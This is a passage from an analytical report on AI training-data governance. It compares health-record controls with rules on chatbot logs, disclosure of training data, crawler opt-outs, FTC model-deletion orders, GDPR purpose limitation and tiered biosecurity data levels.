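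Christakis also argues that because these products fall outside HIPAA, no federal law limits secondary use beyond the companies' own promises. That claim is a little too strong. Amazon's product is linked to its own medical practices, and Amazon says it uses protected health information only as HIPAA permits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that breaks a privacy promise, though it has much less power over one that never made the promise or that openly changes its terms before collecting new data.

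Meta announced in September that it would give Muse users the sixth protection later in 2026. An optional version of the assistant would encrypt a user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds. If it works as described, Meta couldn't train on those conversations even after changing its terms.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can also prevent a company from deleting data it promised to delete. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased. The newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted the logs as possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) calls the demand speculative and overbroad. Because OpenAI is a party to the case, its account is reliable on how it handled the data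 but one-sided on whether the plaintiffs needed the logs.

The order covered free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small organisations, and most API customers. It applied even to chats that users had deleted. At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI also lists its education service as exempt. API customers with zero-retention agreements weren't affected, because OpenAI had never stored their data.

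OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. Its duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. It continued to hold a limited set of user data dating from April to September that year, which the newspaper was still demanding. OpenAI gave no date for deleting this data in its October update.

OpenAI's terms had always allowed for such an order, since they promise deletion within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. English hospitals have a similar exception when a public inquiry halts the destruction of records. But patients usually benefit when old records survive, whereas many people affected by this order had asked OpenAI to erase their chats.

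OpenAI stored the preserved copies separately, gave access only to a small, audited legal and security team, and barred any use except meeting legal obligations. The preservation order didn't change whether OpenAI could train on a user's chats. This arrangement resembles NIH's exception for encrypted research copies, and it shows that a large AI company can separate data kept for inspection from data kept for use when it has to.

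Other people may still see a conversation that is stored separately. Christakis notes that a federal judge later upheld another order in the litigation, which required OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised chat logs. Only customers with zero-retention agreements had dependable protection against both orders. Retaining conversations for safety monitoring removes that protection, so a developer has to weigh the chance of catching misuse against the chance that a court will order it to hand over the same logs.

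### What developers disclose about training data

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), and whether the data includes personal information.

On its training-data page, Meta answers 12 questions that closely match the law's list, although it doesn't mention the law. It confirms that it trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, people's conversations with its AI, licensed data and synthetic data, and that the data may include names and other personal details. It doesn't name any outside datasets or suppliers. It says its models generally learn from "trillions of tokens" and that the data's copyright status depends partly on "the nature of the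 specific data".

Meta's answer about the purpose of its data is no more informative. The company says it selects data to help its models understand and generate language, images, audio and video in a way that is accurate, relevant and safe. Any dataset a developer might want would fit that description, so an outsider couldn't use it to show that Meta had exceeded its stated purpose. The page covers all of Meta's models together. Meta gives no start date for its use of any of the data, on the grounds that collection is continuous.

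Ettinger and colleagues' account of Olmo 3 shows that a developer can disclose much more than Meta does, although Olmo's non-profit team has fewer commercial secrets to protect. Meta could at least name its largest datasets without publishing its filtering methods.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. They must name large public datasets, describe their crawlers and when they collected data, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can submit a shorter list. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so the summaries don't yet cover every model in use.

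A newspaper could check a list of domains to see whether a developer had used its site. The list would probably be less useful to the woman with the stroke blog, because a small site is unlikely to be in the top 10%. If her blog is on a large platform, the platform's name might appear, but that wouldn't show whether the developer had taken her pages. Neither law requires a developer to tell her whether it used her blog.

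Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 developers an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall is due to changes in which companies were scored. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

### Crawlers and websites that refuse

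Website owners who don't want to depend on disclosure can try to keep crawlers out. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets, examined the robots.txt files and terms of about 14,000 web domains. It found that within a year, owners had fully restricted more than 28% of the most important actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. Copies of C4 made before the restrictions still contained the pages.

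Web crawlers don't always follow a site's robots.txt instructions. In 2025 researchers at Duke University changed these instructions on their institution's websites and recorded how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions, and some types, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file. The study is good evidence of how bots behave because the researchers controlled the instructions and could see the visits. But it covers only one university's sites and can't identify the owner of a bot that gives no name.

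TollBit reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. The company helps publishers charge AI bots for access, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. Its figure also combines bots that collect pages for training with bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked a chatbot about it, and several companies argue that robots.txt shouldn't apply to the second kind. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that developers trained on the pages.

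For training data, the more serious gap may be that the basic robots.txt format has no way to permit search indexing while forbidding AI training. It only lets an owner set rules for crawlers, which the owner can identify by name. Companies such as Google have created separate names so that owners can make this distinction. Owners must update the file for each new name, whereas a hospital doesn't have to anticipate the name of every researcher who might want its records.

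### Orders to delete models

The strongest sanction American regulators have used is an order to delete the model as well as the data. The FTC applied it to facial recognition in 2021, in a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them, and had combined images from users' photos with public datasets to train facial recognition software. The settlement required the company to delete the deactivated users' photos and any facial recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

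The company had to give up the models even though it had also trained them on public datasets, so it lost whatever it had gained from that data too. The FTC didn't have to show how much the users' photos had contributed or whether anyone could extract a face from the software. Like the NIH rule on genomic data, the order depended on what had gone into training.

The FTC has used similar terms in other cases. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required the camera company Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition systems built on shoppers' images. The companies could remove all of these specialised systems without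 closing their main business.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with Amazon over children's Alexa voice recordings required the company to delete certain data and stop using it to improve its products, but didn't require it to delete models it had already trained.

No public FTC order appears to have required anyone to delete a large general-purpose model. In the best-known private settlement, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to delete any models.

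One likely reason is that deleting a leading model over one improperly obtained dataset would also discard all its lawful training and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. A regulator could instead order the developer to retrain the model by a fixed date, or to leave the data out of its next model, which it would probably have built anyway. Even then, the regulator would need to know which models had used the data. Ring could trace its algorithms to a defined set of videos, but a developer of general-purpose models could do the same only if it had recorded which models used each dataset and what synthetic text and smaller models were derived from it.

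## Legal and conceptual analysis: data with no single patient and no single purpose

A hospital can use a patient's number to find the record it has to stop using, but a developer has no such identifier for finding everything about her in its data. This weakens the comparison with health records more than the size of the datasets does. Purpose limits carry over better, at least for specialised models, but European law leaves a large gap in those limits for data that a developer scrapes from the web.

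### Who a web page is about

A health record has an identifier, and a known organisation looks after it. The staff who write it owe the patient a duty of care, so she can complain or sue if they misuse it. Some web pages, such as a bus timetable, concern nobody, while others concern several people. The stroke blog's author may also mention her husband's depression and a man she met in rehabilitation. If she asks a developer to delete the blog, she also decides for that man, who might have wanted it deleted years ago.

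Medical records can also contain information about more than one person. If a GP notes that a patient's mother had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, the note reveals that the patient and each of her siblings were born with a 50% risk of it. A genome reveals something about every close relative. By convention, health systems mostly file such information under one patient, and her choices govern it even if her brother would choose differently.

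A developer could adopt a similar convention and let the owner of a site or account decide for everyone mentioned there. That would work fairly well for a blog but badly for a page someone wrote to expose or harass a former partner, because the writer is the person least suited to decide for that partner.

Copies are a problem in both fields. UK Biobank's analysts could at least match a leaked file to a project because they still had the original, but web text often has no master copy. A paragraph from the blog may survive in a news story, a forum post and an archive, and there may be nothing in those copies to link them to her.

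The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users that resemble a doctor's duties to patients. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that profits from its users' data would owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders. Hospitals have financial interests too, and the law still makes doctors put patients first in many situations, so the conflict may be manageable. Training data raises a bigger difficulty, because Balkin's duty depends on a relationship between the company and the person. It could protect a man who tells a chatbot about his stroke, but probably not a blogger whose posts are used for training and who has never used a chatbot.

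### Opting out without a patient number

England's national data opt-out works through the NHS number. A patient registers her choice once, and it applies even to organisations she has never heard of. Before an organisation uses confidential patient information for research or planning, it sends its list of NHS numbers to a central service. The service returns the list without the numbers of people who have opted out, and the organisation removes their records.

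Roughly one patient in 20 has opted out, but this doesn't show that the other 19 approve of every use. Many have probably never heard of the opt-out, and news of one unpopular plan can change the figure quickly. More than a million people opted out in June 2021 alone, after the government announced a plan to collect GP records centrally, which it later postponed indefinitely.

American patients can face more obstacles. In *They said I could opt out of sharing my health data*, Rosenblat (2026) describes trying to opt out at a major hospital that uses MyChart, Epic's patient portal, and dealing with a notary, employees who gave wrong information and a hospital that didn't follow its own policies. Rosenblat also spoke to Shira Fischer, a Boston physician who sought a speech pathologist for her child in 2022. A clinic wanted to record the appointments and use them for training, though it isn't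 clear whether it meant training people or software. When Fischer refused, the clinic wouldn't go ahead, and she eventually found someone else. These accounts can't show how common such obstacles are, but they are a reason not to treat a low opt-out rate as agreement.

For scraped text, the EDPB suggests that developers keep an opt-out list. People could object to the collection of their data from particular websites, even before it begins, by giving details that identify them there. A woman who blogs under her own name at one address could use such a list fairly easily. If she has also posted on four forums under different names, she would have to tell the developer that all the accounts are hers, and then do the same for every other developer. The list still wouldn't exclude a news article that describes her by her job and town.

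A shared register would spare her the repetition, and software could search for her name beyond the sites she lists. But many people share a name, so the software would remove pages about strangers unless she supplied more details. An NHS number avoids this because the health service has already attached it to her records. Nobody has attached such numbers to web pages, and doing so would itself be a serious privacy problem.

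The legal right is also narrower than an opt-out. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large public dataset scraped from the web, notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives no explicit right to opt out of AI training. Under the GDPR's "legitimate interest" basis, an organisation can use personal data without consent when its interest is genuine, the use is necessary, and people's own interests don't outweigh it. People can object when a developer relies on this basis, but the developer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

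The EDPB says regulators applying that balance should consider what people reasonably expect. They can ask whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the developer and whether she even knows that the data is online. Survey evidence on these expectations is thin. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb commissioned a poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. noyb was campaigning against Meta's plans at the time. The question was also about what people want, and someone can expect a company to train on her posts and still dislike it.

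People's expectations are an unstable standard for limiting data use. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that expectations change with practice, so people may come to accept things they would once have thought outrageous. If regulators permit whatever people have learned to expect, a company can gain permission for a practice by continuing it until people expect it.

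### Whether training a general-purpose model is a purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Biega and Finck, a computer scientist and a lawyer, treat these as separate duties, purpose specification and compatible use.

Regulators have rejected some stated purposes as too vague. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, thought that "improving user experience" was generally not specific enough, and in 2014 the Dutch regulator rejected "the provision of the Google service". But a company can often fix this by rewording the purpose. In Biega and Finck's example, a video service replaces "improving user experience" with "provide personalized video recommendations", which would very likely pass. They conclude that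 having to specify a purpose makes an organisation think about its reasons but doesn't really limit what those reasons can be.

Compatible use is a stronger constraint. A regulator compares the old and new purposes and considers the context in which the organisation collected the data, the likely effect on people, and any safeguards. A shop that asks for an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, so medical researchers have more freedom to reuse data than a shop does.

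Critics have argued for years that these duties are incompatible with modern data analysis. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck reply that many systems could manage with much less data. They cite evidence that extra data brings diminishing returns in search, recommendation and image recognition. They also cite simulations in which search and recommendation still worked well after researchers shuffled queries or ratings between users' profiles. They think the real obstacles are a lack of practical guidance, weak enforcement, the cost of removing data from trained models, and conflicts with fairness. Collecting less data can reduce accuracy more for some groups than others, and a company that holds no data on ethnicity can't easily check whether its system discriminates.

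Their defence is convincing for the profiling and recommendation systems they studied. It is weaker for chatbots, because additional data still improves them, if by less each time, and leading developers have been willing to pay heavily for small improvements. It is also harder for a chatbot developer than for a film recommendation service to test which data helps, because a chatbot has thousands of tasks and a page that is useless for most of them may help with one.

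Whether "training a general-purpose model" counts as a purpose depends on how much detail the developer adds. The EDPB expects regulators to ask for the type of model, its expected functions and what the developer already knows about its use, such as any plans to sell it. It accepts that during training a developer may not know every way the model will later be used. It also gives "developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users" as an example of an interest that could be legitimate.

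The UK Information Commissioner's Office took a similar position in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It warned that developers who define their purpose as broadly as "developing a generative AI model" would have difficulty explaining what processing that purpose covers. It also treated building a model and building an application on it as different purposes. Neither regulator is satisfied with that phrase alone, but both would probably accept a fuller description of the same activity.

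The remaining option is a rule about how a purpose is worded. "Training a general-purpose model" describes what a company will make, but not what anyone will do with it. Similarly, a hospital couldn't obtain patient records by saying it wanted to build a database.

The best defense of a broad purpose for AI training is that health systems accept broad purposes too. NIH has a label for general research, and UK Biobank approves exploratory projects. A general ability to use language is also a real product, with uses that nobody could have listed beforehand. But in the health examples, the work stays within one field and a committee sees each project before it starts, whereas an AI developer writes and approves its own purpose.

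Compatible use doesn't fill the gap either. Biega and Finck suggest that, for systems that aim to improve a service, two uses may be compatible if data that improves one also improves the other. If a shop's customers have similar tastes in hiking gear and hiking clothes, the shop could use ratings of one to recommend the other. This test fails for a general-purpose model because training on almost any good text may help with many unrelated tasks, so nearly all uses would count as compatible with each other.

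The test may not apply to scraped pages. On a common reading of the GDPR, the duty binds an organisation to the purpose for which it collected the data. If a developer copies the stroke blog to train a model, training is the original purpose, and the author's reason for writing matters only when a regulator weighs her interests against the developer's. A company that already holds data for another purpose has more to prove. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect such data explicitly to train models and often want to reuse it later. The EDPB's opinion leaves compatibility for national regulators to decide.

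The duty can therefore be stricter for a company the woman has dealt with than for a stranger who scrapes her blog. In NIH's system, by contrast, the label stays with the dataset, so every later researcher has to respect what participants originally agreed to.

Even a company reusing its own data may be able to rely on legitimate interest. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted that Meta had such an interest and refused to stop it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The application was urgent, so the court had little time to examine the evidence.

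### Binding the model to a purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue that the purpose for which data were collected should also limit how a model trained on them is used. They imagine a university hospital that records psychiatric patients' voices and trains a model to detect depression. The patients agree because they want better treatment, and the researchers anonymise both the recordings and the model. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on people who phone to ask for a policy.

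Nobody in the training data has lost any privacy, but the callers, who had nothing to do with the hospital, are harmed. Data protection law covers the insurer's analysis of their voices, but callers who refuse to consent may not get insurance. The example is plausible, since the two researchers found a company offering employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by voice, according to heise online's *AI models*.

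Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A separate rule for datasets would require anyone training on one to prove what those purposes were and to keep both the training and the model's use within them, even if the data was anonymous. Developers would also have to register models that could have high-risk secondary uses.

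This would close the gap for data from strangers, because a developer would have to trace each dataset back to its source. It would also suit medical models. For example, Foresight's COVID-19 restriction would apply for as long as the model existed, even if the weights were shown to be anonymous.

The rule is much harder to apply to a model trained on billions of web pages. One author wanted to share a recipe, another to criticise a mayor, and the woman with the blog to encourage other people recovering from strokes. The only purpose they share may be to have the public read their pages. If that purpose includes training, the rule permits almost any model, and if it doesn't, the rule forbids every general-purpose model trained on the open web.

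A list of forbidden uses would avoid this. The European Health Data Space regulation already bans using health data to set worse insurance terms, whatever the reason for collecting it, and a regulator could apply the same ban to a model without knowing why anyone wrote each page. But unlike purpose limitation, a list would allow any use it did not mention. It would also be hard to enforce once a developer had published the model's weights.

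### When a model counts as personal data

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would apply whether or not a model contained personal data. Under the current GDPR, much depends on whether it does. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) argued that some models could legally count as personal data, because attackers could recover information about the people in the training set. In July 2024, however, Hamburg's data protection authority said that large language models don't store personal data.

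Five months later, the EDPB rejected the general form of Hamburg's claim. Under its test, the chance of extracting personal data from a model must be insignificant "for any data subject". A model would fail if it revealed one person's home address, even if it revealed nothing about a million others, so a low average extraction rate is a poor defence.

The test is less strict about methods. When regulators decide which methods someone is reasonably likely to use, they can consider the cost, the time and the available technology. They can also accept less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anyone can download, so the same weights could be anonymous inside a company and personal data after their release.

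The EDPB also does not accept a failed attack as proof of anonymity, only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tested. It expects developers to document their choice of sources, their filtering and their privacy techniques. If the records don't show that these measures worked, a regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. It makes sense to put this burden on developers, since outsiders find it hard to prove what a model has memorised. But the EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Differential privacy, which it recommends considering, provides a number, though in VaultGemma's case that number applies to a passage of text rather than a person.

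The opinion then considers what happens if a developer trained unlawfully on personal data.

| Situation | Consequence for using the model |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the same company runs it | The regulator decides case by case; the unlawful training counts against a claim of legitimate interest, and an order to delete the data also stops its later use |
| The model retains personal data and another company runs it | The regulator asks whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach |
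| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, but does apply to any personal data collected from its users |

The developer in the last row remains liable for the unlawful training, even though the outcome looks like a way to keep the profits and is certainly more lenient than the American regulator's order against Everalbum. A regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the dataset and, if that is proportionate, the model. The EDPB tells regulators to consider technical and financial feasibility and whether retraining would solve the problem. These considerations will usually favour the owner of a very expensive model.

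The second row matters to hospitals that buy AI products, because a hospital that ignored a published ruling against its supplier would struggle to argue that its own use was lawful. The hospital would also need enough information to check its supplier, and most developers' summaries of their training data don't provide it.

The EDPB did not analyse sensitive data, but it cited a 2023 judgment against Meta that could cause developers more trouble than the anonymity test. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. One exception is for information that a person has deliberately made public. The stroke blogger has probably done so, but a man whose neighbour mentions his HIV status on a forum hasn't. Read literally, the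 judgment could make an entire web crawl unlawful because it included that one comment.

### What courts have said about memorised text

Copyright courts have had to decide more directly whether weights contain the text a model was trained on. On 11 November 2025, eight months before its Suno ruling, the Munich regional court decided GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the model produced the lyrics in response to simple questions, such as a request for a named song's refrain. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and OpenAI agreed that it had trained on them.

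The court concluded that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics. GEMA didn't have to point to identifiable data inside the weights, and the court did not need to decide "how memorization works in detail" (judgment quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) adds that the exception for text and data mining covered copies made while assembling the training dataset, but not the training of the model.

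The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts this with the English ruling in Getty's case a few days earlier, which treated weights as learned patterns that don't contain the works. American courts have sometimes avoided the question. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a dispute over books, the judge considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the authors' sales, and found little proof of that harm.

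The experiments support part of each European position. A court that sees a model reproduce lyrics on request has good reason to call them copies, but memorisation varies so much between works that any general statement about what weights contain will be wrong for some works. The legal position isn't final either, because OpenAI decided to appeal the German ruling, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

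These cases don't decide whether a model contains personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning could help someone whose private writing a chatbot repeats at length. It would help much less when a chatbot gives someone's diagnosis in one word, because the model could have guessed it. The EDPB's definition is wider because it includes inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred. Songwriters also have GEMA to test for their lyrics and pay the lawyers, while the woman with the stroke blog has no such organization and may not know what to test for.

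### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling part of this by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and several other laws. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes two changes that matter for AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. Under a revised definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person.

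The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rejected Article 88c in its April 2026 draft, even though the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported the idea with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). But by 21 October the governments had agreed a negotiating position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) sets out the main terms. Developers could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating AI. People would have a right to object whatever the legal basis, which goes further than current law. Training data could include sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the sensitive data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

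That last concession would let developers suppress data instead of removing it, a distinction that Bogen and colleagues drew for machine unlearning. One comment about a neighbour's HIV status would no longer make the whole crawl unlawful, as it would under a literal reading of the 2023 judgment. The neighbour's protection would depend on how thoroughly the developer had to search its data for health information, because a developer that never searched would rarely find any to delete.

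The governments kept the existing definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymisation with a similar effect. Pseudonymised data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but it would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who could. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in 2025. A rule like this would strengthen the argument that Foresight's researchers held no personal data, but EU law no longer governs the NHS.

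noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the agreement a "digital expropriation" and claims that it would make processing for AI automatically lawful. That seems overstated. As KIberblick explains, the article refers to the ordinary rule on legitimate interest, which still requires a company to weigh people's interests against its own. noyb is on firmer ground when it warns that the permission would cover decades-old posts and people who have never been customers of an AI company. They are also the people least likely to learn that they can object.

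The two accounts differ on how Germany voted. noyb says Germany supported the position, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany joined Austria and Estonia in voting against it. Rudl's account is more detailed and probably right, but the German objections it describes mostly concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote is weak evidence of resistance to AI training.

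None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the national governments and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October.

### Hazards that concern nobody in the data

The EDPB's opinion covers only models trained on personal data. A model trained purely on virus sequences falls outside it, however dangerous its abilities.

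A paper that explains how to make a virus spread more easily between mammals may contain no personal data except its authors' names and employers. Tiers based on personal sensitivity would therefore put it in the least restricted level, well below the stroke blog. Neither removing the names nor getting the authors' consent would reduce the risk to everyone else, and none of those people could opt out, because the paper is not about them.

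Retention dates also work differently. A diagnosis usually becomes less sensitive after the patient and close family have died, but a laboratory method may become more dangerous over time as equipment gets cheaper and more people can follow it.

Health systems have experience with this kind of danger, though they manage it separately from patient records. Laboratories sort their work with microbes into four biosafety levels according to how easily the organism spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. A developer could borrow the idea of tiers from medical records and the criteria for assigning data to them from laboratory biosafety.

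Each document would then need two labels, one for personal sensitivity and one for danger to the public. The stroke blog would rate high only on the first, and the virus paper only on the second. Hospital data from an outbreak of a new disease could be restricted on both grounds if it included patients' movements and the sequence of the virus. A researcher cleared to see one part might have no reason to see the other.

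The two labels would also need different kinds of evidence. To apply a patient's restrictions, a hospital has to know where the information came from, which is why health-data rules cover identifiers, agreements and approved copies in such detail. For the virus paper, the source hardly matters, because a textbook, a leaked notebook and another model's answer are equally dangerous if they give the same working instructions. A developer therefore has to judge what the text says, even when its origin is fully documented.

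## Proposals for tiered control of training data, with a worked example

Researchers have proposed several controls on AI training data that resemble those on health records. Some cover data on its way from its producer to the company that trains on it. Others sort pathogen data by how dangerous it could make a model, or extend a hospital's responsibility for its data to models trained on that data. None covers a developer's whole training pipeline, so the worked example below combines parts of each.

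### Controls along the supply chain

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, list 15 possible controls and concentrate on five:

- *Canary tokens:* Data producers plant canaries in their own text, so that they can later check whether a model trained on it.
- *Filtering:* Developers remove malicious content from the data for pretraining and later stages.
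- *Dataset reporting:* Developers and data vendors have to report what their datasets contain.
- *Dataset security:* Companies protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, against theft.
- *Customer checks:* Vendors find out who is buying data, much as banks check who is opening an account.

Canary tokens would give data owners evidence of their own, but a token that appears only once will rarely work. Hayes and colleagues could barely detect individual records in large models trained once on each document. A newspaper could repeat the token on thousands of pages, but deduplication might remove the copies. Slightly different versions of the token would be harder to remove, and Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies still add to memorisation.

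Customer checks let a vendor refuse to sell a hazardous dataset to an anonymous buyer, but the vendor can't see what an approved buyer does with the data. The UK Biobank records listed on Xianyu came from hospitals that had passed the biobank's checks.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is hard to govern. One company's use of a dataset doesn't leave less for others, owners often can't stop others from using it, copying is easy, and developers can increasingly generate substitutes. Unlike shipments of computer chips, which a regulator can count, a dataset can cross a border without anyone noticing.

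*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), an earlier proposal, argues that a small model with the right data can match a larger one, so rules that apply only above a certain model size will miss some dangerous models. It proposes assessing a model's size and data together. The remedy could be to shrink the model or remove part of the dataset, but the proposal leaves that decision to the developer, who has the most to lose from either.

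### Biosecurity data levels

The most detailed tiers are for pathogen data. They appeared in *Science* in February 2026, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full. Each tier is called a "Biosecurity Data Level" (BDL) and depends on what an AI model could learn from the data. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

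| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys and watermarks as well |
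| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or evade immunity and medicines | Users with approval for the specific use | A secure data environment, decoy records and monitoring of how each user types |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Users screened in advance | Facial recognition and a record of the data's origin as well |

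The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0. The higher levels depend on functional data, which links a virus's genes to its behaviour, because Bloomfield and colleagues expect genetic sequences alone to reveal much less about that behaviour. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If those models keep improving, they will have to redraw the levels.

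Many of the safeguards target problems that UK Biobank had. Software would flag a researcher who downloads unusually large amounts of data a week before leaving their job. A decoy record might describe a protein that could not fold, so an honest researcher would have little reason to open it. Monitoring typing patterns could expose someone using a colleague's login, although learning each user's habits takes months and the monitoring would put honest scientists under constant surveillance.

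In the secure environment, output checks would cover dangerous biology as well as private information. The operator would forbid exporting model weights trained on highly hazardous data. This is stricter than NIH's rule on genomic models, which lets approved users share weights with each other.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, trained committees would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private companies, unlike many American research rules, which apply only to institutions with government grants.

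Existing policies ask scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". The proposal criticises this test as too vague, but its own levels use the same phrase. It leaves the board to turn those levels into objective rules, such as lists of virus families and quantities of data. Until the board does that, two committees could assign different levels to the same dataset.

The scheme would cover only newly created data, which makes it more practical because nobody has to withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories already hold. But those sequences would remain available, so BDL-1 would do little at first. Maiwald and colleagues reversed their virus filters for less than $80 of computing, mostly with public sequences. The higher levels look more useful, since a laboratory has to run expensive experiments to produce functional data and can restrict the results from the start.

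Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework and its comparison with health records. But Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers supported data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. General support is weaker evidence that the researchers agreed on these particular levels.

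### From datasets to the models trained on them

*Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, July 2026), a report for the US health department, applies similar ideas to a planned public repository of de-identified patient data for AI training. It proposes two tiers of access. Anyone could use low-risk data, while researchers who want sensitive data, such as records of rare diseases, would sign a time-limited data use agreement.

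The framework separates three jobs that a small organisation might give to one person. A governance committee, including patients, sets the rules and may review requests for riskier data. Data stewards check the quality of datasets and whether users follow the rules. Data custodians run the systems. The repository would audit itself at least once a year and publish the results, and contributors would set a date for their datasets to be removed.

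A companion report, ASPE's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), draws on 34 publications and describes the weaknesses of both tiers. With open access, nobody can track who uses the data or why. Controlled access depends on recipients being honest and can shut out smaller institutions.

Ryan and colleagues set end dates for the data but not for the models trained on it. Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026) address that omission in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*. They argue that most earlier uses of health data produced a limited finding, while training produces a working model with "no expiration date" that companies can sell worldwide. In their example, five health systems supply the data and 50 use the model, so it is unclear who is responsible for the model.

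They would require at least four things of a medical model:

- a record of where its training data came from
- tests at other institutions before those institutions use it
- continued monitoring as medical practice changes
- accountability that follows the model throughout its life.

Their main concern is that a model can work badly outside the hospital that produced its data. For instance, a model trained at a teaching hospital that treats suspected sepsis aggressively will learn different patterns from one trained at a community hospital, even if both hospitals keep perfect records. The four requirements address that problem well, but they still leave the model without an expiry date, so a company could meet all four and keep running it indefinitely after every patient had withdrawn.

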